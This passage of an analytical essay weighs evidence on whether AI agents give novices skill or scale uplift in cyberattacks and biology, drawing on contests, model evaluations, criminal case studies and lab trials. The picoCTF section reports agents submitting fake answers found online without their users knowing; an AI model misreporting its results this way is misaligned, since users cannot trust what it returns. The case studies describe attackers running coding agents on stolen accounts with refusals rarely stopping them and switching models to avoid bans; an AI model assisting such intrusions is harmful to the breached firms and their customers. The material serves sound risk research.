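The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern. Hack The Box calculated the 3.2 figure by dividing the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' rate for each challenge and averaging the ratios. A challenge that few humans solved can have a very high ratio and pull up the average. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams solved 27% and human teams 16%, a ratio of only 1.7. If the "top 5%" means the top 5% of each group, the elite AI results come from just six teams. Sources also disagree about overall speed. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 1.4 times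 as fast, using median times, whereas Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average.

A more serious problem is that teams decided for themselves whether to enter with AI. Those who set up an agent for a hacking contest in 2025 were probably more experienced than those who didn't, in which case part of the AI teams' advantage was their own skill. Hack The Box's 2026 competition suggests that this kind of selection is strong. According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, 54 teams had agent accounts, including 33 of the top 100 teams and 17 of the top 25. Agents may have helped them rank that high, but Hack The Box does not draw that conclusion, and Help Net Security concludes that the best teams had simply made AI part of how they work.

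Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells security training and advises employers to invest in both that and AI skills, so it has a reason to present AI as powerful but in need of trained people, which is what it found. It did publish figures unflattering to AI, including three challenges that no AI team completed. NeuroGrid had several times as many teams as RAND's trial had people, but it is much weaker evidence about cause and effect.

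Student competitions give a better view of actual beginners. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analyzed six years of picoCTF, a contest that Carnegie Mellon University runs for students and independent learners. In 2026 it had 14,286 participants, including 4,338 in middle or high school. In most earlier years, between 20% and 26% of active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge, but in 2026 nearly half did. Among American middle and high school teams, the share rose from about one in five to one in two in a single year.

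Kearns and colleagues could not see who used AI, so their evidence is circumstantial. They considered whether the challenges had become easier, answers had leaked, or a more talented group had entered, and found none of these explanations convincing. For example, the typical hard challenge was first solved after five minutes in 2026, too soon for leaked answers to have spread, compared with about 40 minutes in the two previous years. AI is the most plausible explanation, especially since coding agents became common around then. First-time participants are not always novices, but it is hard to believe that so many schoolchildren learned to hack properly within a year.

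### How quickly these results go out of date

RAND's trial was already out of date when it appeared. The organization METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

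At that rate, the horizon grows almost fivefold in eight months. The AI in the retest came eight months after the trial's newest chatbots, and about eight more months have passed since then. METR's tasks are not attacks, so attackers' abilities may not have grown as fast. But with AI improving this quickly, a trial that takes a year to plan, run and publish will usually describe models that few people still use.

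Tests of models on hacking tasks show a similar jump. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* describes two rounds of tests by the security company Forescout. In the first, 55% of models failed at basic research into software weaknesses and 93% failed to develop a way to exploit one. In the second, every 2026 model completed both research tasks, half managed a simple exploit without help, and two managed a more complex one. Those two were Opus 4.6, which RAND used in its retest, and Kimi K2.5. Because Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, nobody can now withdraw that level of ability. Forescout still found large differences between models.

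AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks. Each tenfold increase in the computing a given model could use brought roughly the same amount of further progress, and AISI saw no plateau. A user who doesn't understand why an attack has stalled can therefore sometimes get further by paying for the agent to keep trying.

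### What hacking exercises leave out

A capture-the-flag challenge is designed to have a solution, and participants know they have solved it when they find the hidden text. Someone attacking a real computer has neither assurance. When some picoCTF participants let agents submit answers without supervision or careful checking, the organizers saw several agents submit fake answers they had found on outside websites. The users had no idea where the answers had come from.

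Failed attempts also have no consequences in most exercises, whereas on a company's network each one may alert somebody, so exercises probably overstate how well beginners would do in a real attack. If each attempt had a 10% chance of triggering an alarm, an expert who needed one attempt would go unnoticed 90% of the time, but a novice who needed 20, the number the Klagenfurt novice made on the unsolved exercise, would go unnoticed only 12% of the time. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that the practice systems in their retest had no defenders, and want future tests to include people who can detect an attack and respond. Those defenders would have AI too, and neither RAND study measured the effect of that.

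Exercises can also understate the danger. Participants must attack the system they are given, but a criminal who only wants money can move on to an easier victim. If an attack has a 2% chance of working on any one company, trying it on 100 similar companies gives an 87% chance of at least one success. Participants also stop after a few hours, while an AI agent can continue overnight.

AISI has made its exercises harder in response to better models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into a better-protected network in every completed run without human help. The designers had not deliberately built a route into this network, and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed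 every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

This answers the objection that agents succeed only where someone has planted a weakness, but not the objection about defenders, since no security team was watching. Thesis9 notes that a mistake in the set-up also gave the model a head start. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so a novice with an ordinary account should not expect the same results.

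Premise 2 now has good support for one kind of target, an unmonitored computer with known weaknesses. In 2025 most people lacked the skill to break into the harder practice systems even with a chatbot, but by April 2026 a public agent could supply that skill for a few dollars. The premise is less certain for guarded networks, where the obstacle may be avoiding detection. The complaints that Hughes and colleagues found on criminal forums also suggest that lack of skill may not have been what kept people from crime, even where it kept them from breaking into systems. Records of real intrusions are better evidence on that point than any exercise.

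None of these studies tested anyone like the dishonest clerk, who has a login and doesn't need to break in. The firm's protection against such a clerk depends on which records the login gives access to and whether anyone would notice the clerk copying thousands of them.

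## What recorded attacks show about the people behind them

The RAND retest included no novices, so it did not show what a novice could do against a real company. In June 2026, OALABS, a group of security researchers, described a man who may be an example of such an attacker.

### Fourteen companies and a few vague instructions

A man broke into a server and used it to run two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The server's owner noticed, downloaded his entire working folder and gave it to OALABS. The folder contained logs of more than 1,000 sessions, including his prompts. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the logs record breaches of at least 14 companies.

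His prompts are the best evidence that he lacked skill. He often gave Claude only a vague order of a few words, and the agent then looked for a way in, wrote the code, checked that it worked and collected the data. OALABS concluded that the agent supplied much of the technical ability that he "appeared to lack". He was also bad at hiding his identity. He asked Claude to edit his résumé, which included his full name, and later confirmed his home internet address to the agent. The researchers believe he is a young man living in Ethiopia.

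This evidence isn't conclusive, because an expert who trusts an agent may also type three words and let it work, and skilled criminals make careless mistakes too. The attacker had also acquired several stolen copies of Claude Code and taken over a server, which few office workers would know how to do. But he may have bought some of that access or had an agent do the work, and a skilled attacker would presumably have given more direction over 1,000 sessions. He was probably a hobbyist, like the young man behind the Kournikova worm, and the agent probably gave him skill uplift by letting him break into companies that he couldn't have broken into alone.

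He seems to have had more trouble making money. After each successful breach, Claude drafted a report that estimated the data's value in dollars, and he eventually got a list of ways to profit from it. The logs contain no sign that any of them worked. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used vague low skill prompts in Claude and Codex* likewise reports that OALABS found no evidence of sales or extortion, though the 14 companies had still lost control of their data. He could have sold something without mentioning it to an agent, but his case resembles the complaints Hughes and colleagues found on criminal forums from people who had a finished program and couldn't earn anything from it.

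Refusals seldom stopped him. In the whole record, Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex flagged one, mostly when he asked about making money.

### The stolen agent

The copy of Claude Code on the server had belonged to a software developer. An installed agent typically keeps its user's login details on the computer, so anyone who copies the files containing them may be able to use the account.

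Stolen access comes up repeatedly in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic notes that a thief can sell the access, run attacks at the victim's expense, and hide behind the victim's name. One political activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen access keys. A separate group took a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others.

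A firm that installs agents for all its staff has many more copies to protect. Suppose thieves copy one installed agent in a thousand each year, and the thefts are independent. A firm with agents on 20 developers' computers then has a 2% annual chance of losing at least one, while a firm with agents on 2,000 employees' computers has an 86% chance. A clerk may also be less likely than a developer to notice strange activity on the account.

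For most models, such a theft doesn't add many people to those who can build hazardous systems, because the thief could have opened an account. It saves the thief money and directs suspicion at an innocent employee. It matters more for a model that only approved customers may use, because a thief with a customer's login can skip the approval check. Anthropic describes a similar attempt, in which a Russian speaker who wanted to reach an unreleased Claude model attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Every attempt to reach that model failed, but the attacker stole one company's keys to released models from several providers.

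Employees can also give attackers their access unknowingly. One group that Anthropic investigated sold discounted access to Claude, secretly supplied a different model, and stole the customers' login details. A clerk whose employer provides no AI tool, or only a slow one, might find such an offer attractive.

### A trained attacker without a computing degree

On October 26, 2026, Seoul police announced that they had caught seven people they suspect of stealing 8.2 million personal and internal records from more than 90 organizations. The victims included hospitals, golf courses and private academies, some of which held data on children. A funeral company lost 1.22 million records.

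Korean newspapers treated the case as a sign that anyone can now hack. *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취* (유, 2026) said in its headline that "anyone can hack" had become reality and stressed that the culprit had not studied information technology. 박 (2026) drew the same lesson in *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미*.

The alleged leader, who is 32, studied arts and sports, and he told investigators that he had learned to hack from YouTube videos and blogs. But he also worked at a security company from 2019 to 2022, carrying out mock attacks, according to *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026). *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (The Korea Times, 2026) mentions the same job. Up to three years of that work is better preparation for this crime than most computing degrees. RAND would probably have counted him among its technical participants.

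His case is better evidence of what AI does for someone who can already hack. At first he used a program that scans websites for weaknesses. At the end of August 2026 he added a coding agent and ARTEX, a free program that uses AI to carry out the mock break-ins that companies usually hire experts to do. Police say he then broke into 60 organizations in 44 days. That leaves about 30 of the roughly 90 for the preceding year.

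| | Before the AI agents | With the AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2025 to August 30, 2026 | August 31 to October 13, 2026 |
| Length | About 360 days | 44 days |
| Victims | About 30 | 60 |
| Average time per victim | About 12 days | About 18 hours |

The rate rose roughly sixteenfold, though police gave the total only as "over 90". If it was 95, there were 35 earlier victims and the rate rose fourteenfold. It would be a remarkable coincidence if causes other than AI had produced most of the rise just as the leader began using agents, but they may explain some of it. He may have worked longer hours in the autumn, accomplices may have joined late, and police may have found more of the recent victims because the evidence was fresher.

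This is mainly scale uplift. He was already breaking into an organization every couple of weeks before he used an agent, so he was already capable of such attacks. Murray and colleagues define volume uplift by the number of attempts, but the police counted successes, so the factor of 16 combines any increase in attempts with any improvement in his success rate. Some of the 60 may have been too difficult for him before, which would be skill uplift, but we can't tell from the rate alone.

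For the victims, the effect was about as bad as if 15 equally capable hackers had joined him. Police said that an operation of this size used to require a whole criminal organization. The group demanded 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 organizations, an average of about $7,200 each. Few criminals would spend two weeks breaking into a golf course or a wholesale firm for that amount, but it might be worth 18 hours, especially since an agent works alone for most of that time. Anthropic's 2026 report also argues that cheaper attacks make smaller targets worthwhile.

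### The attacks on South Korean financial firms

ARTEX was also the main tool in a series of attacks on South Korean financial firms from late September to early October 2026. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reports the damage as of October 14. The exposed data included names, contact details and resident registration numbers, but regulators found no evidence that account or card numbers had leaked. The number of customers affected varied widely. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000, while Hana Bank reported 89.

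Nobody has firmly identified the attacker. The security company CrowdStrike found records of the attacker's AI sessions on publicly readable servers. Coker (2026) reports in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* that CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. In one session, the user asked for help with a security researcher's résumé and gave an age of 26, a university and a home city in southern China. But Lee (2026) notes in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the user had first entered a birth date that would make them 19, and that the details remain unverified. A man who answered a phone number that CrowdStrike published told reporters he knew nothing about the matter. Police were still considering whether the attacker was an individual or an organized group.

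If the résumé is genuine, the attacker may have had professional training, like the leader of the Korean ring. If it's false, it is almost no evidence of their skill. The attacker also asked an AI where criminals usually sell stolen Korean data, which suggests they were new to that market, but not necessarily to hacking.

The use of ARTEX is also a poor guide to who is behind an attack, because a former professional, an unidentified thief and an espionage group all chose it. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes the espionage group.

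ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so it has to connect to one. The attacker connected it to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model, for most of its work. The attacker also used Claude Code, but some of those sessions ran on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, or on Grok 4.6. The use of Claude Code therefore doesn't show how much Anthropic's own models contributed. If any one of these companies had banned the attacker, the attacker would probably have lost little more than the time needed to switch models.

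In Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers says AI allowed one person to attack many organizations in a very short time. This is scale uplift if the attacker could have breached one bank without AI, and skill uplift if not. The attack may not have required much skill. Regulators inspected 555 financial firms and found deficiencies at 130 (23%), including missing security updates and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring. Nobody has shown that these failings let the attacker in, but firms with them resemble the unmonitored practice computers that agents now break into easily.

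### How much prior skill still matters

In August 2025 Anthropic described a person who sold ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and who seemed unable to write such software without AI. If that is right, AI enabled someone who could otherwise only have bought an attack kit to make and sell one. Each customer may then attack several victims, so improving one seller's skills could do more harm than improving the skills of many buyers.

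It is hard to judge someone's ability from their conversations with an AI, though, because a competent programmer may also delegate everything. A sale doesn't prove that the product worked. Another criminal in Anthropic's account, who stole data and demanded money for it, gave Claude Code a file describing preferred methods of attack. A beginner probably wouldn't have such preferences.

Two later studies disagree about how much skill still matters. For *Keep going bro, you've got this*, Talos, a security research team at the technology company Cisco, studied records of AI sessions that attackers had left exposed. The team concluded that a person's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. The novices in these records did produce malicious programs, but the programs had few functions and the novices could hardly improve them.

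One of these novices had an AI write a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. The user's questions showed little understanding of how the program worked. When the devices failed to connect properly, the user had to ask the AI for each repair, and its replies contained more and more objections. This is a fragile kind of skill uplift, since the user depends on the AI to keep the tool working.

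Another of Talos's subjects knew the bulk email business well but had little skill at writing software. The AI built a platform for sending messages to tens of millions of addresses, many of whose owners had probably never agreed to receive them. The operator often typed little more than "u do it". The platform's sender authentication failed throughout the recorded period, and the AI spent much of its time fixing problems caused by its own earlier changes. But the operator knew enough about email to notice when the delivery figures were implausible, and made the AI investigate.

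That operator is a better model for a dishonest employee than the man OALABS studied. Someone who understands a business, its data and its customers may lack only the ability to program, which the AI supplies. The same knowledge helps them recognize a wrong result even if they can't read the code.

Anthropic goes further than Talos in its 2026 report, arguing that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its best example is the activist who used stolen keys. This one person got inside at least 14 of 42 European political parties, media outlets and related organizations, and built a website where people could look up the personal details of those linked to a political movement. But other attackers in the report had relevant training. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were studying computing at university, and one of them had interned at a security company.

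The two studies mostly compare different things. Anthropic compares one person who has AI with the team the same operation would once have needed, so it largely measures how much labor AI saves. Talos compares novices and experts who all have AI. If AI let everyone do ten times as much damage, a novice would go from 1 unit to 10 and an expert from 10 to 100. The novice would then match an expert without AI, as Anthropic's argument implies, but the gap between them would have grown from 9 units to 90, in line with Talos's finding. Anthropic also found that people still choose the targets and decide how to make money from the results, so agents have not replaced every skill a criminal needs.

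Talos's evidence covers hackers with a wide range of ability. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that these hackers, at every skill level, relied mostly on closed models, which run on their makers' computers, rather than open-weight ones.

### Who gets caught and who gets published

OALABS, Talos and CrowdStrike all learned about attackers from files the attackers had left unprotected. Careful criminals leave fewer of these, so the known cases probably include too many novices. Suppose 100 novices and 100 experts use agents for crime, and 20 of the novices but two of the experts expose their logs. Researchers would then see 22 offenders, 91% of them novices, although novices make up half of the total. Such cases can therefore make it look as though AI mainly helps novices, even if experts do most of the damage.

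Attempts that fail early are even harder to find, because there is no break-in to report. The OALABS case shows that at least one apparently unskilled person succeeded. If he was the only one to succeed out of ten similar people who tried, the success rate would be 10%, but if 10,000 had tried, it would be 0.01%. In a population of a million similar people, the first rate would mean that 100,000 were capable, and the second that only 100 were. The formula for the capable population needs this rate, which can't be calculated from successes alone. The activist breached 14 of 42 targets, but that is one person's success rate across targets, not the share of people who succeed.

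Security companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. CrowdStrike and Cisco sell protection against attacks, so they have the same commercial interest as Red Access and Escape. Anthropic's incentives are more mixed, because a report on misuse makes the company look vigilant but also shows that criminals find its product useful. The published cases are therefore poor evidence of how common such attacks are, though this doesn't make any of them false.

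The logs also cover only people who used AI, so there is no comparison group. The Korean ring is the best evidence of cause and effect because police could count the same man's victims before and after he began using agents, but he was not a novice.

Counts of software flaws don't depend on catching attackers, but they are easy to misread because the share of flaws exploited can stay the same while the number rises. If researchers record 10,000 flaws one year and 20,000 the next, and attackers exploit 2% of them each year, the number of exploited flaws doubles from 200 to 400.

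Counts of exploited flaws can't show who the attackers are. A flaw counts once whether one spy or 10,000 amateurs exploit it, so a crowd of newcomers who all used the same few flaws would hardly change the total. Beginners may not need new flaws, since none of the operations in Anthropic's 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique, and many firms leave old weaknesses unfixed.

### Employees who misuse a tool from work

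Nobody in these cases is known to have misused an AI tool that their employer supplied. The closest workplace connection involves a developer whose copy of Claude Code ended up on the OALABS attacker's server, but that developer was a victim.

We can't tell much from these cases about how often employees use AI to steal data, because the evidence comes mainly from investigations of break-ins, and a dishonest clerk who already has access doesn't need to break in. The clerk's request to copy the customer list into a file looks much like a request for a monthly report, and an AI company that reviews the conversation sees a paying business customer doing ordinary work. An employer that discovers the theft may dismiss the clerk quietly rather than tell its customers.

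Even a large rise in such thefts could produce very few public cases. A thousand firms like the invented one with 10,000 employees would have about 11 capable thieves in total without AI and 61 with it. If a tenth of them stole something each year, thefts would rise from about one a year to about six. If only a tenth of those thefts became public, there would be one public case about every nine years without AI and one about every 20 months with it. Coding agents became common only around the start of 2026, so even having no public cases would not yet be reassuring.

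## Hazards that also need laboratory skill, materials or machines

The attackers in those cases had a finished tool as soon as the code ran, but someone with a plan for a physical hazard still has to make it. In a biology laboratory, that means handling living material, which can die or become contaminated for reasons the plan doesn't cover. If this hands-on work stops most people, an AI that supplies only plans would hardly increase the number who can succeed, and premise 2 would fail for biological hazards.

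### Skill that people learn by doing

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, such as balancing on a bicycle. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Making of a Biosafety Officer* credits the term to the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Laboratory workers use tacit knowledge to judge whether cells look healthy or to keep a sample clean while moving it. A beginner can read a good description of either task and still get it wrong the first few times.

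Tacit knowledge can limit who succeeds even when information is available to everyone. Suppose 20% of novices can put together a correct plan, and 5% of those with a correct plan can carry it out. Then 1% succeed. An AI that gave every novice a correct plan would raise the success rate fivefold, to 5%, but improving the plans further would not raise it any more.

People disagree about how long manual laboratory skills take to learn. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together easy and difficult skills. It estimates that a beginner needs days to learn basic manual techniques with a supervisor and weeks without one. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years by the same estimate, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. The paper argues that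 the simplest ways to misuse biology need only the basic skills, so society shouldn't rely on inexperience for protection.

Jia and colleagues at SecureBio, an organization that tries to reduce biological risks, cite the number of biology graduates as evidence that basic skills are within reach. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Most of those graduates had teachers, though, so the number is a poor guide to what someone can learn alone. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology had already made some tacit knowledge easier to pass on before chatbots. A video, for example, can show a hand movement that a manual describes badly.

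### A trial in a real laboratory

The largest public test of AI's effect on this kind of work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 novices, defined as people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so as a group they started with more relevant education than the clerk at the wholesale firm.

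The AI group used the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests or answers. The other group could read websites and forums and watch videos. Nobody in either group could ask another person for help.

The tasks modeled the laboratory work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no procedure, and had to pick supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

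| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI gave no detectable help with the main goal, but it seemed to help with growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in that task is statistically significant only among people who attended at least 35 sessions. Looking at this group is reasonable because nearly the same number of people attended fewer sessions with AI (13) as without it (12).

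Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the AI group completed each step except the last one in the DNA task. This resembles what RAND found in its cyberattack trial, where AI mostly helped novices get started.

More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which supports Jia and colleagues' view of basic skills. Hong and colleagues had expected that task to be hard for the usual reasons, such as the need to keep everything sterile and to judge cells by eye. Almost everyone failed the later tasks.

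### How much nine completions can tell

Only nine people finished, so a few chance differences could have changed the result. If three more people with AI had finished, the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it would have been 1.38 instead of 0.79. The 95% confidence interval for the observed ratio is 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

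Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and 153 people would have been enough to detect that difference. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. By that estimate, if 20% of novices could do a task without AI, about 28% could do it with AI. The probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%. This analysis uses far more of the evidence than the main result, but it deserves less weight because they chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

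The estimate makes very large effects unlikely, and fivefold uplift is well outside the range. The result applies only to models from mid-2025 and to people who had eight weeks, a working laboratory and a list of supplies. Hong and colleagues left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. A real attempt would be harder, so neither 5.2% nor 6.6% is a good estimate of the share of novices who could make a virus on their own.

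The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, helped pay for the trial. It had no authority over the design, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know who had used AI.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, had concluded from examples of what models could explain that models could already guide motivated users toward biological weapons. Hong and colleagues measured what people managed to do with such explanations, which is closer to what premise 2 is about. However, the paid students in their study may have lacked the motivation Brent and McKelvey had in mind.

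### What forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before anyone knew them. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks with only the internet and 27% with AI. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest to the actual results, with forecasts of 8% and 16%. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. They may have forgotten how often their own first experiments failed. However, 17 people are too few to be sure that virologists in general would predict less accurately.

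The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people with AI would succeed, because their forecast of 27% is far too high to fit with four completions out of 77. They may have been right about AI's relative effect, since their forecasts imply a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the trial's range.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It rose to 0.7% when the forecasters were asked to imagine a later trial with fivefold uplift. They apparently regarded laboratory skill as one obstacle among several, since a fivefold improvement in it raised their estimate of the risk less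 than fivefold.

The median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. These predictions look low given what researchers have since learned about why the first group failed.

### Novices at a screen

AI helps novices much more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer), Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of difficult biology problems to people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, did longer computing tasks with or without AI.

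Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one:

- Odds without AI = 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.053
- Odds with AI ≈ 0.053 × 4.16 ≈ 0.22
- Accuracy with AI ≈ 0.22 ÷ 1.22 ≈ 18%

Novices' accuracy with AI therefore rose roughly 3.4-fold, from about 5% to a little over 17%. That is still a large improvement, but they got more than four in five answers wrong.

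On three of the four tests with expert results, novices with AI did better than experts without it. On questions about practical problems in virology, for instance, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The comparison favors the novices somewhat, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. It also doesn't show that novices with AI would beat experts with AI, whom they would have to match today.

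AI showed no benefit in one task, a long virology design exercise in which novices scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper that contained the key information, and they suspect this is why AI added so little. The measured uplift therefore seems to have depended on what novices had without AI. They also warn that the participants' instructions had an omission and that the models refused some requests, so this exercise is weaker evidence than the others.

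The models often did better alone than with a novice. In a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices using AI scored 25.3%. In cyberattacks, a coding agent could close much of this gap by doing the work itself, but in a laboratory somebody still has to carry out the agent's instructions.

The evidence from written attack plans is more mixed. Gupta and colleagues had experts grade non-experts' plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some of the plans that people wrote with an AI model Amazon was testing before release received ratings comparable to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks. So help with technical explanations didn't always make the whole plan much better, even on paper.

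### Why the two kinds of test disagree

The obvious explanation is that novices lacked manual skill. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because they could watch someone do the work. The AI users' belief that the models were helping declined between the second and eighth weeks, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

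A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center, suggests the same conclusion. Ten employees with no biology lab experience tried to get a microbe to produce a particular protein, some with an AI reasoning model and some with only the internet. Those with AI did slightly better, but with ten people the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers assumed from the start that people without biology training usually lack skill more than knowledge.

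Novices also have trouble describing their problem. The experts who write test questions use the right technical terms and include the relevant facts, but a beginner whose cells are dying has to work out which facts matter before asking. A photograph might have helped, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded one. More use of AI did not predict success at growing cells, so infrequent use does not fully explain the difficulty.

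In a later study, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found a third reason, bad advice from the models. They and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND went through the AI group's chats and notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task. That task starts with choosing which pieces of DNA to join and by what general method, which people can do entirely on a computer.

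Hong and colleagues counted 56 participants as choosing correctly, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. The handwork may therefore not have been the main obstacle, even though only 12 of the 56 made the right product.

| Stage of the DNA task, AI group | People |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
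| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Among people with a workable plan, the success rate at the bench was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%), not 12 out of 56 (21%). If the other 31 people who requested materials had also had a workable plan and done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who got the plan right may also have been more careful at the bench.

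Both planning and handwork were bottlenecks, since 17 of the 29 failed even with the right plan. Of the two, planning is the one that new models can fix. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they cope better with the badly written questions novices ask. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift. Like RAND's conclusion about coding agents, this is an inference, because they tested the new models without recruiting new novices.

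### What the 2026 models can do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have replaced every model that Hong and colleagues tested. METR, which had a researcher on the trial, counted four new leading models while it ran. METR wants at least two such trials a year, and considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than the cost of $1.9 million. Four people had worked on the project for more than a year.

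Newer tests of the models themselves suggest that laboratory judgment is still difficult for them. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 149 cases in which scientists had changed a published procedure to suit their own experiment, and asked nine models to make each change. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 59.2% of the points, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Jia and colleagues think people take months or years to learn skills such as adapting procedures.

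Choosing the next experiment was harder. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects up to a point where the laboratory had to decide what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria based on the laboratory's actual decision, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. These scores may be too harsh, because a decision that differs from the laboratory's isn't necessarily bad. The agents interpreted earlier results well, and one-sentence hints showed that they already had much of the knowledge they needed. An expert might supply such a hint without thinking, but a novice wouldn't know which hint to give.

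Anthropic nevertheless treats its recent models as able to help people with modest training make known chemical and biological weapons. Its lower threshold, CB-1, covers weapons of these kinds that already exist. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's policy, describes a CB-1 model as one that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the protections for that level, as it had Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's September 2026 system card, a safety report published with a model, puts Claude Opus 5.5 in the same category.

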